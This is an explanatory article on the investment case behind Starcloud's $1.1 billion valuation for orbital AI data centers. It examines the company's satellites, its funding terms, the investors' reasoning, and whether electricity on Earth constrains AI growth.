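# The investor case for orbital AI data centers behind Starcloud's $1.1 billion valuation

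## Starcloud and its March 2026 funding round

Starcloud, based in Redmond, Washington, puts AI chips on satellites and plans to sell computing from orbit much as Amazon and Microsoft sell it from data centers on the ground. On March 30, 2026, the company announced that it had raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. It was then a little over two years old and had one satellite in orbit, which weighed about 60 kilograms. It had 13 employees, according to Payload's *Starcloud Raises $170M Series A at $1.1B Valuation*. Very little of the $1.1 billion can have been for what Starcloud already owned. The investors were buying a share of a business that might exist in the 2030s, if orbit turns out to be a good place to run AI and a startup can keep a piece of that market.

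### Computing in orbit

A data center houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. An orbital data center does this with one or more satellites, using solar panels for power, radiators that give off waste heat as infrared light, and laser or radio links for data. The operator can sell computing, or it can sell space and power to customers who bring their own chips, an arrangement the industry calls colocation. So far, the term "data center" overstates what has been built. Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, said of the company's first satellite that "calling it a data center is a stretch" in *The case for data centers in space*, an interview with McKinsey, where he used to work.

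The design depends heavily on whether the chips are used for training or inference. Training creates an AI model. Thousands of chips process a huge body of data and constantly exchange results, so they have to sit close together on very fast links. Inference is running the finished model for users, and one chip or a small group can usually handle a request. A fleet of separate satellites is therefore fairly well suited to inference, while training a large model in orbit would take one enormous structure or satellites flying in very tight formation.

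In most low orbits, a satellite passes through Earth's shadow on every lap of about an hour and a half, so it needs batteries and its panels sit idle for much of the time. Starcloud wants a dawn-dusk orbit, which runs nearly over the poles and follows the line on the ground where day meets night, so the Sun stays to one side of the satellite all the way round. If the plane of this orbit stayed fixed relative to the stars, Earth's movement around the Sun would bring the satellite into shadow within a few months. However, Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the extra pull slowly turns the plane. At the right tilt and altitude, the plane turns once a year and keeps pace with the Sun.

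In their white paper *Why we should train AI in space*, Starcloud's three founders, Feilden, Oltean and Johnston (2024), expected solar panels in orbit to yield more than 95% of their theoretical maximum over a year. The median American solar farm yields 24%. Sunlight is also about 40% stronger above the atmosphere, so a panel in orbit would produce over five times as much energy as the same panel on the ground. Johnston told McKinsey the figure was about eight times. Given the white paper's other numbers, that would require a comparison with a ground panel that yields about 17%, at a cloudier site than the typical American one.

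A kilowatt (kW) of power is roughly what a microwave oven draws, a megawatt (MW) is a thousand kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. In 2024 Feilden and colleagues put a large data center at about 100 MW. The data centers under construction in the United States by March 2026 totaled more than 25 GW, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres*, while the roughly 10,000 satellites of Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, generated about 200 MW in total.

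Energy is priced in cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), which is one kilowatt of power for one hour, and launches are priced in dollars per kilogram carried to orbit. The two prices are linked only in orbit, where a satellite generates its own electricity instead of buying it. Its energy cost per kilowatt-hour is the cost of building and launching its solar panels, divided by all the kilowatt-hours they produce before they wear out.

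The white paper's worked example assumed that one $5 million launch would carry a 40 MW data center, with solar cells at three cents a watt adding $1.2 million. Over ten years 40 MW comes to about 3.5 billion kWh, so the energy would cost roughly 0.2 cents per kWh, against a wholesale price of about 4.5 cents in the United States. This estimate was generous even by the white paper's own figures. The founders wrote elsewhere that the solar panels and radiators would need about as many launches as the computers, which would nearly double the cost per kWh. They also gave the launch price as about $30 per kilogram, although $5 million for a 100-tonne load works out at $50. By March 2026 the company's estimates were far more conservative. The Next Web reported a target of about five cents per kWh, on condition that launch prices fall to about $500 per kilogram.

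### From Lumen Orbit to Starcloud

Johnston dates the idea to a weekend trip to Texas, where he saw the site at which SpaceX builds Starship, the very large, fully reusable rocket it is developing. He had previously worked at McKinsey on satellite projects for national space agencies, according to SpaceNews' *Starcloud achieves unicorn status with $170 million raise for orbital data centers*. He asked an old friend, Ezra Feilden, what cheap launch might make possible. Feilden has a doctorate and had spent a decade designing satellites, partly at Airbus. The third founder, Adi Oltean, had worked on Starlink at SpaceX and on cloud computing at Microsoft. Feilden became chief technology officer and Oltean chief engineer.

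They first considered space-based solar power, an old proposal to collect sunlight in orbit and beam the energy down, but most of the energy is lost on the way. In *Greetings, Earthlings*, a conversation with the venture firm Sequoia Capital, Johnston recalled noticing that most new energy projects on Earth were being built to power data centers anyway. That meant the data centers could be put in orbit and use the solar power there.

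They founded the company in El Segundo, California, in January 2024 as Lumen Orbit, and moved it to Redmond a month later to be near engineers at Starlink, Amazon and Microsoft. That summer it went through Y Combinator, an accelerator for very young companies that ends with a "demo day" where they pitch to investors. In its launch post there, *Data Centers in Space*, Starcloud promised a larger satellite every year until it reached gigawatt scale.

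The white paper came out around the same time, and its plan looks very different from the one investors backed in 2026. The founders proposed a single 5 GW cluster for training the largest AI models, with a solar array measuring about four kilometers by four. Computers would launch in containers of up to 100 tonnes, dock within a few hundred meters of one another, and be replaced as they aged, so that the whole structure would last at least ten years. To load very large training datasets, the founders suggested shuttles, small modules launched from the ground full of storage drives.

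The current design keeps almost none of this. Starcloud now wants a constellation of separate satellites, mainly for inference, and in February 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to fly up to 88,000 of them. Each would work for about five years without repairs and then burn up in the atmosphere. Starcloud would no longer have to assemble a structure kilometers wide in space, which was the hardest part of the old plan. But it also gives up, at least for now, the customers the white paper was written for, and it has half as long to recover the cost of each launch.

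Starcloud raised fairly small amounts at first. Data Center Dynamics reported a seed round, the first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, of more than $10 million in 2024. The company raised more in early 2025, when it also took the name Starcloud after a legal challenge from the telecoms firm Lumen Technologies. Its seed funding reportedly totaled about $34 million, though Starcloud's own rounded totals imply about $30 million.

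Starcloud's first satellite, Starcloud-1, launched on November 2, 2025 as a rideshare on a SpaceX Falcon 9, sharing the rocket with many other customers' small satellites. In its announcement of the March round, Starcloud (2026) said it had designed, built and launched the satellite with $3 million of pre-seed funding. That is remarkably cheap if correct, though the company had raised several times as much by the launch date. In orbit, the satellite ran a version of a Google AI model and trained a very small model.

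### The satellites

Starcloud has flown one design and planned two more. The masses below come from SpaceNews, as do the power figures for the second and third designs. Mass per kilowatt is mass divided by power, and it matters because every kilogram must be launched.

| | Starcloud-1 | Starcloud-2 | Starcloud-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In orbit since November 2025 | Two booked for 2027 | Planned for 2028 or later |
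| Mass | 60 kg | 450 kg | About 3 tonnes |
| Power | About 1 kW (disputed, see below) | About 8 kW | About 200 kW |
| Mass per kilowatt | About 60 kg/kW | About 56 kg/kW | About 15 kg/kW |
| Chips | One Nvidia H100 and smaller chips | Several, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell | Starcloud's or the customer's own |
| Purpose | Test data-center chips in orbit | First paid work, for other satellites and for users on the ground | Inference at a cost that competes with Earth |
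| Rocket | Falcon 9 rideshare | Rideshare | Starship, about 50 per launch |

Starcloud's figures for the power of Starcloud-1 conflict. Johnston described it to McKinsey as a satellite of roughly one kilowatt with five graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI work. But the company also says that Starcloud-2, at 8 kW, will generate 100 times as much power as Starcloud-1, which implies about 80 watts for the first satellite. An H100 at full load draws several hundred watts. Perhaps the panels produce about 80 watts on average and the satellite runs its chips in bursts from a battery, which would reconcile the two figures. If so, its mass per kilowatt of steady power is closer to 750 kg than to 60 kg.

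Starcloud-2 is the first Starcloud satellite meant to earn money. It will carry Nvidia chips, server hardware from Amazon's cloud division and some bitcoin-mining chips. Starcloud says its radiator will be the largest that any commercial satellite has unfolded in space. One early customer is Crusoe, which rents out AI computing. In March, the launch was planned for October 2026. By August, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* (2026), Starcloud had booked two of the satellites on rideshare launches in 2027, so it has already fallen behind on its promise of a larger satellite every year. For scale, 8 kW is about a fifteenth of the power the white paper allowed for one rack of Nvidia's AI servers.

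The valuation depends on Starcloud-3. Its shape suits the dispenser SpaceX built to deploy Starlink satellites from Starship, and each launch of fifty would add about 10 MW. Ten such launches would match a single 100 MW data center. At three tonnes each, fifty satellites would weigh 150 tonnes, which is 50% more than the white paper expected a rocket of this class to lift into the orbit Starcloud needs.

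The design of Starcloud-3 is still changing. In December 2025 Johnston described it to GeekWire as a spacecraft of about two tonnes and 100 kW, and less than four months later it had grown to three tonnes and 200 kW. The new version needs a quarter less mass per kilowatt than the old one, and almost three-quarters less than Starcloud-2, which has yet to fly. Johnston did tell SpaceNews in March that the company had welded a first chassis. Boyle (2026) reported in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* that Starcloud has since added a side project, a prototype that the space company Firefly is due to carry to lunar orbit in 2028.

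### The terms of the round

The March financing was a Series A, the stage that normally follows seed money, and it came in two parts. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the first with participation from EQT Ventures, and the two firms led the second together. EQT Ventures belongs to EQT, a large private equity group that, according to Starcloud, owns more than 70 data centers on the ground. The deal made Starcloud a "unicorn", a private company worth over $1 billion, 17 months after its demo day, faster than any Y Combinator company before it.

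The Information described the $1.1 billion valuation as including the new investment, which makes it a post-money figure. A post-money valuation is the price per share that new investors paid, multiplied by all the company's shares, including the new ones. Subtracting the $170 million investment leaves $930 million for the existing company. If every new share sold at the same price, the small group of investors who agreed to it received about 15.5% of Starcloud. Starcloud announced one valuation and did not say how the money was divided between the tranches or whether both had the same price, so Benchmark's first shares may have been cheaper.

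The other backers were mostly venture firms: NFX, Nebular, Adjacent, 776 Ventures, Fuse Ventures, Manhattan West and Y Combinator. Monolith Power Systems, which makes power-management chips, also joined. Three individuals invested too: Stephen Wilson, a retired general and former vice chief of staff of the US Air Force; Dennis Muilenburg, who used to run Boeing; and Kevin Johnson, who used to run Starbucks.

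Accounts of the round differ on whether Macquarie Capital invested. The original release, preserved in talkSatellite's *Starcloud Raises $170M Series A at $1.1bn Valuation*, listed Macquarie Capital and called it the world's largest infrastructure fund. Starcloud then replaced the release with a corrected version that omits Macquarie, without giving a reason. Via Satellite's *Starcloud Raises $170M to Fund Orbital Data Center Plans* carries an editor's note that a correction had removed an investor, while Payload refers more narrowly to "funds administered by Macquarie Capital". The difference matters a little because infrastructure funds usually buy assets with steady income, so an investment by one would suggest that orbital computing had begun to look like such an asset. On the corrected list, the money came from venture capital and one company from the chip industry.

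Johnston told Payload that he could easily have raised three times as much at the same price. His claim gained some support in August, when an extension of the round raised another $250 million at a $2.3 billion valuation.

Chetan Puttagunta, a general partner at Benchmark, joined Starcloud's board as part of the deal. Starcloud said the money would pay for a factory, more staff, future launch contracts, and the design and construction of Starcloud-3. The factory is in Woodinville, near Redmond. Johnston told SpaceNews that he wants to build the satellites in-house "because the cost equation is brutal". He hoped to have as many as 50 employees by the end of 2026; in August there were 25.

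## What the backers said and the argument it implies

Puttagunta is the only investor quoted in Starcloud's release announcing the March round. His five-sentence statement is the nearest thing to a public explanation of the $1.1 billion price from anyone who agreed to pay it. He called the present "the early innings of a decades-long buildout of AI infrastructure" and presented orbital data centers as a solution to the difficulty of scaling that infrastructure on Earth. He credited Starcloud's engineers with breakthroughs in power and cooling and with better manufacturing methods, and said the most notable thing was how little capital they had used.

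A long build-out would be just as good a reason to buy shares in a chip maker or a builder of ordinary data centers. The cooling argument is specific to Starcloud, but in March the company had little evidence for it from orbit. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud-1's electronics sit in a material that melts as it absorbs heat, and that the satellite cannot run them continuously. Starcloud had tested the big radiator for its next satellite only in chambers on the ground, so Puttagunta was presumably judging designs and ground tests.

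The evidence for thrift is better. Starcloud built and launched a working satellite in 21 months on $3 million. Johnston has put the cost at only $2 million including launch, against quotes of $75 million to $100 million from established contractors, according to Summify's *Building the First Data Centers in Space*, an automated summary of a Y Combinator video. But a cheap 60-kilogram test satellite mostly shows that the team is quick and resourceful. Starcloud-3 will be fifty times heavier, and it has to be cheap to mass-produce and work for about five years.

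Puttagunta did not mention launch prices, the cost of computing in orbit, customers or SpaceX. A statement in a press release is partly advertising, and Benchmark presumably looked into all of these before it invested, but its conclusions are not public. Summify describes Starcloud as Benchmark's first space investment. In the video, Johnston said investors had become interested partly because, after a fall in software shares, they were less sure that software companies could keep competitors out and found hardware more attractive.

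### NFX and the backers who gave no reasons

NFX led the 2024 seed round, which valued the company at $40 million, and its general partner Morgan Beller joined the board (TechCrunch, *200 VCs wanted to get into Lumen Orbit's $11M seed round*, 2024). Beller and a colleague, Daniel Museles, explained their reasoning in an essay for NFX after SpaceX decided in early 2026 to acquire xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

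Their argument is mainly about timing. Investors in a new technology's infrastructure do best if they buy before the winners are obvious and before it takes billions of dollars to compete. Beller and Museles thought that moment had passed in AI but not in space, though 2026 was probably the last year in which early-stage investors could get large stakes across the space industry. They expected launch to become cheap and routine, which would make other businesses possible, including computing in orbit. They also expected several large winners in each part of the industry, with only a handful of companies like SpaceX active in all of them. They called Starcloud a frontrunner in orbital computing.

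The essay has little evidence on costs. It cites a record 330 launches worldwide in 2025, which shows that rockets are flying more often, but it gives no price per kilogram. NFX also owns part of Stoke Space, a rocket startup that the essay names alongside SpaceX as a likely winner, so NFX has a second reason to want investors to believe in cheap launch. NFX invested in Starcloud at a $40 million valuation. By March 2026 the valuation was about 27 times higher, and the argument for investing early is a much weaker reason to invest at that price.

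Starcloud made real but small progress in those 15 months, with one test satellite and designs for larger ones. Opinion about the whole field changed much more. Beller and Museles recalled that when they invested, data centers in space seemed "borderline insane to the uninitiated", and that the conversation changed within months. Johnston told TechCrunch that more than 200 venture firms had contacted him about the seed round, while in the Y Combinator video he spoke of more than 100 rejections. Both can be true, since some of the firms that contacted him may have decided not to invest.

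Y Combinator, 776 Ventures, Macquarie and Manhattan West appear not to have publicly explained why they invested. Y Combinator's website carries a pitch for the company, but Starcloud wrote it. Reuters' Akash Sriram reported that In-Q-Tel, the Central Intelligence Agency's venture firm, was an earlier backer. Its reasons are not public either. It may simply want the technology, since Johnston told Reuters that Starcloud's main committed contracts were for other spacecraft, including Defense Department satellites.

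Manhattan West later led the August extension, and one of its investors, Lauren Selig, became a board observer. Even then, the only investor quoted in the announcement was the networking company Cisco, according to StorageNewsletter's *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation to Scale AI* (2026). Cisco talked about bringing its data center expertise to orbit but gave no view on costs or demand.

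Nvidia also joined in August, and its decision may be the most informative of any backer's. Johnston said that Nvidia did far more technical checking than any venture firm and invested because of the data from Starcloud-1, according to Payload's *Starcloud Announces $250M Series A Extension*. If so, the company that knows the chips best was encouraged by how they behaved in orbit. But this is Johnston's account, and Nvidia has other reasons to invest. It is developing a processor module for space that Starcloud will both test and buy.

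### What EQT and Macquarie add

EQT runs many separate funds, and its investment in Starcloud did not come from the ones that own data centers. EQT's name could still suggest that an experienced data center owner had examined orbital computing and decided to invest, and Starcloud encouraged that reading by mentioning the group's 70-odd data centers in its release.

The investor was EQT Ventures, an early-stage fund that mostly backs European startups. It normally invests between 2 million and 30 million euros in a company, according to EQT, whose funds manage 269 billion euros in total. If it kept to that range, its stake in Starcloud cost the equivalent of at most about 0.01% of that total. The fund had some experience with the space industry, having backed a spacecraft maker, The Exploration Company, in 2023. On its website, EQT Ventures describes Starcloud in the startup's own words and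 gives no reasons for the investment.

EQT's data centers belong to a different part of the group, the infrastructure funds. These funds back EdgeConneX, which builds large data centers for hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest clouds. EQT Ventures promises its startups access to customers and advisers across the group, so EdgeConneX could become useful to Starcloud. But that access doesn't show that the infrastructure funds would invest in orbital data centers themselves.

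In June 2026 another fund, EQT X, agreed to buy Exolaunch, a German company that arranges launches and releases satellites from rockets. EQT called this its private equity arm's first investment in space and expected to complete it in the last quarter of 2026. A partner at the firm named "orbital compute" as a growing use, after connectivity and Earth observation. But Exolaunch already had more than 200 customers and had deployed over 790 satellites. It earns money from launches whatever the satellites are used for, so the purchase makes sense even without large data centers in space. In August, EQT announced that its Scaleup Europe Fund had co-led a $1 billion round in ICEYE, a radar-satellite company (EQT, 2026). That investment doesn't depend on orbital data centers either. EQT is clearly interested in the space industry, but its only known direct investment in orbital data centers is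 the venture stake.

Macquarie's role is less clear. Starcloud seems to have confused two parts of the Australian group in its first release, since corrected. Macquarie Capital is the group's advisory and investment arm, while Macquarie Asset Management runs the infrastructure funds. The "funds administered by Macquarie Capital" in Payload's account could be money it looks after for others. The August announcement did not list Macquarie among the returning investors. Macquarie-linked money may well have gone into Starcloud, but there is no good evidence that it came from an infrastructure fund.

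### Johnston's pitch

Johnston gave the fullest public version of the case in his interview with Sequoia Capital, which was online by March 20, 2026, ten days before Starcloud announced the round. In it he says the company has "just filed" for its 88,000 satellites. Starcloud filed in February, so the recording probably dates from February or March. He was therefore making this pitch at about the time investors were agreeing to the price, though he was not speaking for them.

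Sequoia had a financial interest in its guest's company through a scout fund that had taken part in the seed round. Scout funds let founders and other outsiders invest small amounts of a large venture firm's money, so the stake is weak evidence of what Sequoia's partners thought. Sequoia also has what Johnston called a "massive SpaceX position", and SpaceX would gain from a rush to launch data centers. When Johnston declined to discuss some of Starcloud's test results, co-host Pat Grady reassured him that it was "a friendly audience". The hosts asked sensible questions about maintenance, customers and SpaceX but did not challenge his cost figures.

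Johnston's main argument is about marginal cost, the cost of adding one more data center. On Earth, he said, this rises with every site because developers use the easiest places first, leaving land that is more expensive, harder to get permits for or further from spare electricity. In orbit it falls, because manufacturers get better at building satellites as they build more of them, and rockets get cheaper as they fly more often. If both trends continue, adding a data center eventually costs less in orbit than on Earth, and after that it makes no sense to build on the ground.

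He also compared the cost of solar power on Earth and in orbit. A solar project on Earth needs land with permits, batteries, backup power and panels. A satellite needs no land, hardly any batteries and far fewer panels, but it adds the cost of launch. Orbit becomes cheaper once launch costs less than those savings, which he thought would happen at around $500 per kilogram. He expected at least half of all new computing capacity to go into orbit within five to ten years, at a cost approaching $1 trillion a year.

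The argument is simple and could be right, but it compares the scarcest inputs on Earth, such as land and permits, with the most mass-produced ones in space. Factories also get better at making the solar panels, batteries and gas turbines that power data centers on the ground. If the cost of that equipment falls faster than the cost of land and permits rises, the marginal cost on Earth need not rise.

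Orbit has scarcities too, and Johnston described two in the same interview. He expected the most valuable orbital slots to fill up within ten years, after which their holders could sell them. He also said SpaceX was building a launch monopoly that would be one of the most entrenched monopolies of all time. This is a serious problem for his argument, because a monopolist does not have to pass on lower costs. Starship could become very cheap for SpaceX to fly while Starcloud still paid close to the old price.

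Starcloud also needs a way to pay for its early satellites, before orbit becomes cheaper. It gets some of the learning for free, since SpaceX will fly Starship for its own satellites anyway. To cover the rest, Johnston was counting on edge computing, which means processing data in orbit for other satellites. He said these customers pay about a thousand times as much per hour of chip time as customers on the ground, and that this work could keep Starcloud going if Starship came two or three years late.

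That might save the company, but it would not make Starcloud worth $1.1 billion unless edge computing became a large market. Johnston said that anyone who does not expect launch costs to fall should think Starcloud "a terrible business", while anyone who does should think it might become the biggest business ever. He told Payload that competing with data centers on Earth does not work at Falcon 9's launch costs "under any scenario, really".

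Johnston gave Payload another reason for the high price that has little to do with engineering. Everybody wanted a share of orbital computing, he said, and "who else are you going to back?" He thought Google and Amazon were not realistic options and Starcloud was far ahead of any other startup. He left out SpaceX, whose shares some investors already owned, but he had a point about scarcity. If many funds want to own part of a new industry and only one startup has flown the hardware, they may bid up its shares without working out whether orbit will ever be cheaper. The $1.1 billion price is therefore weak evidence that investors accepted every step of Johnston's argument.

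### The case in six premises

No investor has published the whole case for Starcloud at this price. Their statements and Johnston's pitch together imply a case that depends on six premises. If an investor gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the whole case would have about a 26% chance of being true, which a venture fund can accept if the payoff is big enough. The premises also affect one another. For example, if AI companies could not get enough electricity on Earth at any price, they might pay extra for computing in orbit, and Starcloud could succeed without being cheaper.

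1. Electricity on Earth limits the growth of AI computing, and will go on doing so long enough for orbit to matter. Puttagunta stated a broader version of this, about the difficulty of scaling AI infrastructure on Earth. The specific claim about electricity is Starcloud's, and EQT repeats it on its website in the company's words.
2. Satellites can power and cool data-center chips, and keep them working for about five years. Puttagunta stated part of this when he praised Starcloud's progress on power and cooling. That the chips will last is an inference from the company's plans.
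3. At a launch price that rockets could realistically reach, computing in orbit costs less than computing on Earth. None of the investors has stated this publicly. It comes from Johnston, and the plan for 88,000 satellites makes little sense without it.
4. Launches at that price go on sale soon enough, and Starcloud can get both the rockets and a license for its satellites. Beller and Museles of NFX stated that launch is becoming cheap and available, but gave no price or date. The rest is inferred.
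5. Enough customers will buy computing in orbit. This is also inferred. Puttagunta expects decades of spending on AI infrastructure, but he did not say how much of it would go to satellites.
6. A startup can keep a profitable share of the market beside SpaceX, which controls the rockets and plans orbital data centers of its own. Beller and Museles stated most of this when they predicted several large winners in each part of the space industry. That Starcloud will be one of them, and make a good profit, is an inference from the price.

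## Whether electricity on Earth is the limit on AI computing

The first premise, that electricity on Earth limits the growth of AI computing, has to stay true well into the 2030s. Starcloud-3 will not fly before 2028, and a large constellation would take years more to build, so a shortage that ended in 2029 would do little for Starcloud's investors.

### Scarce, late or expensive

When people warn that AI is running out of power, they may mean that the country cannot generate enough electricity, at any price, for all the data centers companies want to build. They may mean only that a new site waits years for firm power, a delay the industry calls "time to power". Or they may mean that electricity is expensive enough to hold AI back.

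A shortage of electricity on Earth would help Starcloud most, because customers would then pay extra for computing in orbit. Delays in getting electricity help only if Starcloud can have a satellite working before its customers can get power some other way. High electricity prices help only if electricity makes up a large part of the cost of AI computing.

Starcloud might also succeed without any of these. The research group Forethought noted in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) that the case for orbit can rest either on limits to building on Earth or on lower costs in space. With cheap enough launch, computing in orbit could cost less even if power on the ground were plentiful. Until then, difficulty building on Earth is the main reason a customer whose users are on Earth would pay for orbit.

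### How much electricity data centers will need

The standard American forecast comes from the federally funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2024 the lab estimated that US data centers had used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) converts these totals into average power by dividing them by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives 20.1 GW for 2023 and 37.1 to 66.2 GW for 2028. Data centers would then need 17 to 46 GW more than in 2023, which means adding 3.4 to 9.2 GW of round-the-clock supply every year.

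The lab has since replaced that forecast. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024 and forecasts 464 TWh in 2028, an average of about 53 GW, near the middle of the old range. Its central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 74 GW, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh. That would raise data centers' share of American electricity from 4.7% in 2024 to 11.8%. Grid connections have to be larger than this average load because data centers keep a lot of capacity in reserve for backup and maintenance. If they use half their capacity on average, they will need 148 GW of connections by 2030, an increase of 17.4 GW a year.

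Smith and colleagues built this forecast from expected shipments of chips and servers, and did not model whether the grid could supply enough power. The 649 TWh is therefore what the chips would use if it could.

Comparing growth rates makes the problem look worse than it is. The insurance broker Howden calculated that power to data centers has grown 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown 2% (Arshad 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). But data centers took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth equals about 1% of the whole grid, or half of what the grid adds in a typical year. The other half is still too little for everyone else, because factories, electric cars and electric heating are also using more. Smith and colleagues expect data centers to cause about a third of the growth in demand between 2024 and 2030.

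Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that America has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to get it to the right places. Some signs do point to real scarcity, though. Gillett reports that ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028. PJM, the largest American grid, failed in 2025 to buy enough future capacity for its projected demand.

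A grid has to meet demand in its most strained hours, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, the grid would have room for another 76 GW if data centers partly shut down at those peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%. That cut equals about 22 hours a year at full power. The added 76 GW is more than the growth of about 52 GW that Smith and colleagues expect in average data center demand between 2024 and 2030. Ostrovsky admits that data centers would already be shutting down at peaks if it were easy. But the estimate suggests that the United States is further from a hard limit on electricity than the annual totals imply.

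### Waiting for the grid

The evidence for delay is much stronger. Power plants and data centers wait in separate queues for permission to connect to the grid, so a long wait in one queue does not prove a long wait in the other.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) reports that a typical power plant completed in 2008 took 22 months to go from its connection request to commercial operation. That time rose steadily, to 36 months for plants completed in 2015 and 55 months for those completed in 2024. The wait may now have peaked. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), from the queue-tracking company Interconnection.fyi, gives a median of 5.5 years for plants completed in 2025 and 4.8 years for those completed in the first half of 2026.

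Data centers can wait even longer for a connection, up to seven years in some regions, according to *Large Load Reform*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor cites an average of seven years for a 100 MW connection from Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the large cluster of data centers in Northern Virginia. Rabobank puts the usual range at three to seven years, compared with one to two years to build the data center. A developer who applied for a connection on the day construction began could have a finished building standing idle for one to six years.

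Some of the requests in this queue are probably for projects that will never be built. By April 2026, large customers had asked to connect about 410 GW in Texas alone, nearly three times what Smith and colleagues expect all American data centers to need in 2030. Developers can apply in several places and build in only one, or none. Federal regulators are also trying to speed up connections for large customers. If the speculative projects drop out and the reforms work, the wait could be considerably shorter by the time Starcloud has much computing capacity to sell.

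Johnston has said that permitting a new 100 MW energy project on Earth takes five to ten years. Five years is close to the national median for power plants, while ten is nearer to the worst case. In PJM, the average time from application to operation passed eight years in 2025, according to an analysis by the research organization RMI reported in Quartz (2026). In Texas, projects that reached construction in 2025 had spent an average of 2.9 years in the queue, according to Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*, but that figure doesn't include construction time.

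"Permitting" is also the wrong word for most of this time, which includes engineering studies, contracts, financing and construction. However, the medians count only completed plants. Of the capacity that developers proposed between 2000 and 2020, just 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%, according to the American Public Power Association. Johnston's range fairly describes a grid-connected project in a crowded region, but not a data center that does not use the grid.

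### Data centers with their own power plants

Many developers now plan to generate their own electricity on site, usually from natural gas. The industry calls this "behind the meter" because the power never passes through the utility's meter. About a third of planned American data centers would work this way, according to a study by the research firm Cleanview covered in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

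The fastest example is xAI's first large data center in Memphis, which is larger than Johnston's 100 MW example. Ostrovsky writes that xAI brought the 140 MW site online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. The project is a poor model for the whole industry, though, because the turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods.

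Developers are ordering larger plants. OpenAI and Oracle ordered 2.3 GW of on-site gas generation for a Texas site in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centers. Demand for gas turbines has left manufacturers with backlogs of several years, according to Forethought. Utilities and other power producers want turbines too. The total capacity of gas plants waiting to join the grid grew from 247 GW to 305 GW in the first half of 2026, by Interconnection.fyi's count. Turbines could therefore become the next thing developers have to wait for.

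High demand also brings in new suppliers. The Korean manufacturer Doosan took a 1.9 GW order to supply xAI, and Wärtsilä, a Finnish company known for ship engines, now sells similar engines to data centers. A developer who cannot get gas equipment can use solar panels and batteries instead, though they cost more.

Epoch AI doubts that power will stop the growth of AI in the United States, though in 2024 it expected power to limit the size of AI training runs before chip manufacturing did. By December 2025, four of its researchers were explaining "why power is less of a bottleneck than you think" in a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Ostrovsky says American supply will "probably" keep up with demand. He points out that electricity generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, so past growth is a poor guide to how fast the country could build if customers were willing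 to pay. AI companies are willing to pay because energy costs little compared with chips.

The record so far supports him. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Individual projects have waited, but the industry as a whole has found ways around the grid. The argument is weaker for the 2030s. Ostrovsky estimates that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, and he acknowledges that utilities might not keep up. One company can pay to get turbines sooner, but the industry gets more of them only when manufacturers expand their factories.

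Power could set a firmer limit on single sites. The largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW, and training one leading AI model could take 10 GW by 2030. Developers could get around this limit by linking several data centers with optical fiber. Starcloud's separate satellites would help little with such training, since they are suited to inference.

### What electricity costs beside the chips

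Forethought estimated the cost of building and running 1 GW of AI computing for five years. With an ordinary grid connection, the total is $37.6 billion, of which $25.6 billion (68%) goes on chips and other computing hardware. The remaining $12 billion covers everything else, including the building, cooling, staff and electricity.

Electricity is a small part of that total. A constant draw of one gigawatt for five years uses 43.8 billion kWh. At the wholesale price of 4.5 cents per kWh in Starcloud's white paper, this costs about $2 billion, or roughly 5% of the total. Data centers pay more than the wholesale price, and cooling adds to the bill, but even at ten cents per kWh the electricity would cost $4.4 billion, about a sixth as much as the hardware.

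Rising prices make little difference to this. Wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest cost 76% more in early 2026 than a year before, and data centers caused up to a quarter of the increase, according to Ostrovsky. A permanent rise of 76% on the white paper's price would add $1.5 billion, or 4%, to Forethought's total. Data centers may also have to pay more toward new power lines and plants. Researchers at Cornell University found that data centers in four grids paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025, Arshad reports. The other $5.1 billion matters to the households that pay it, but it is less than 1% of the roughly $750 billion that Rabobank estimates the five largest cloud companies are spending on new facilities and equipment in 2026.

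SemiAnalysis estimates that 1 GW of computing can bring in $100 billion a year from inference. At that rate, a one-week delay would lose about as much revenue as five years of wholesale electricity costs. The estimate is surely near the top of the range, because it assumes that the operator can sell all its capacity at the prices charged for leading AI models. A company that only rents out chips earns much less. But even if the true figure were a tenth as high, a ten-week delay would lose as much revenue as the electricity costs.

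Developers can therefore afford expensive power if it comes quickly. Forethought estimated that a site with its own solar panels and gas backup would cost $36.8 billion over five years, slightly less than a grid-connected site. That was its optimistic case, and Rabobank says on-site power usually costs more than grid power. A site that relies on solar panels and batteries would cost $42.5 billion, 13% more than a grid-connected one. At SemiAnalysis's revenue figure, it would earn back the difference by opening 18 days sooner. At a tenth of that figure, it would have to open six months sooner, which is still short compared with the waits for a grid connection.

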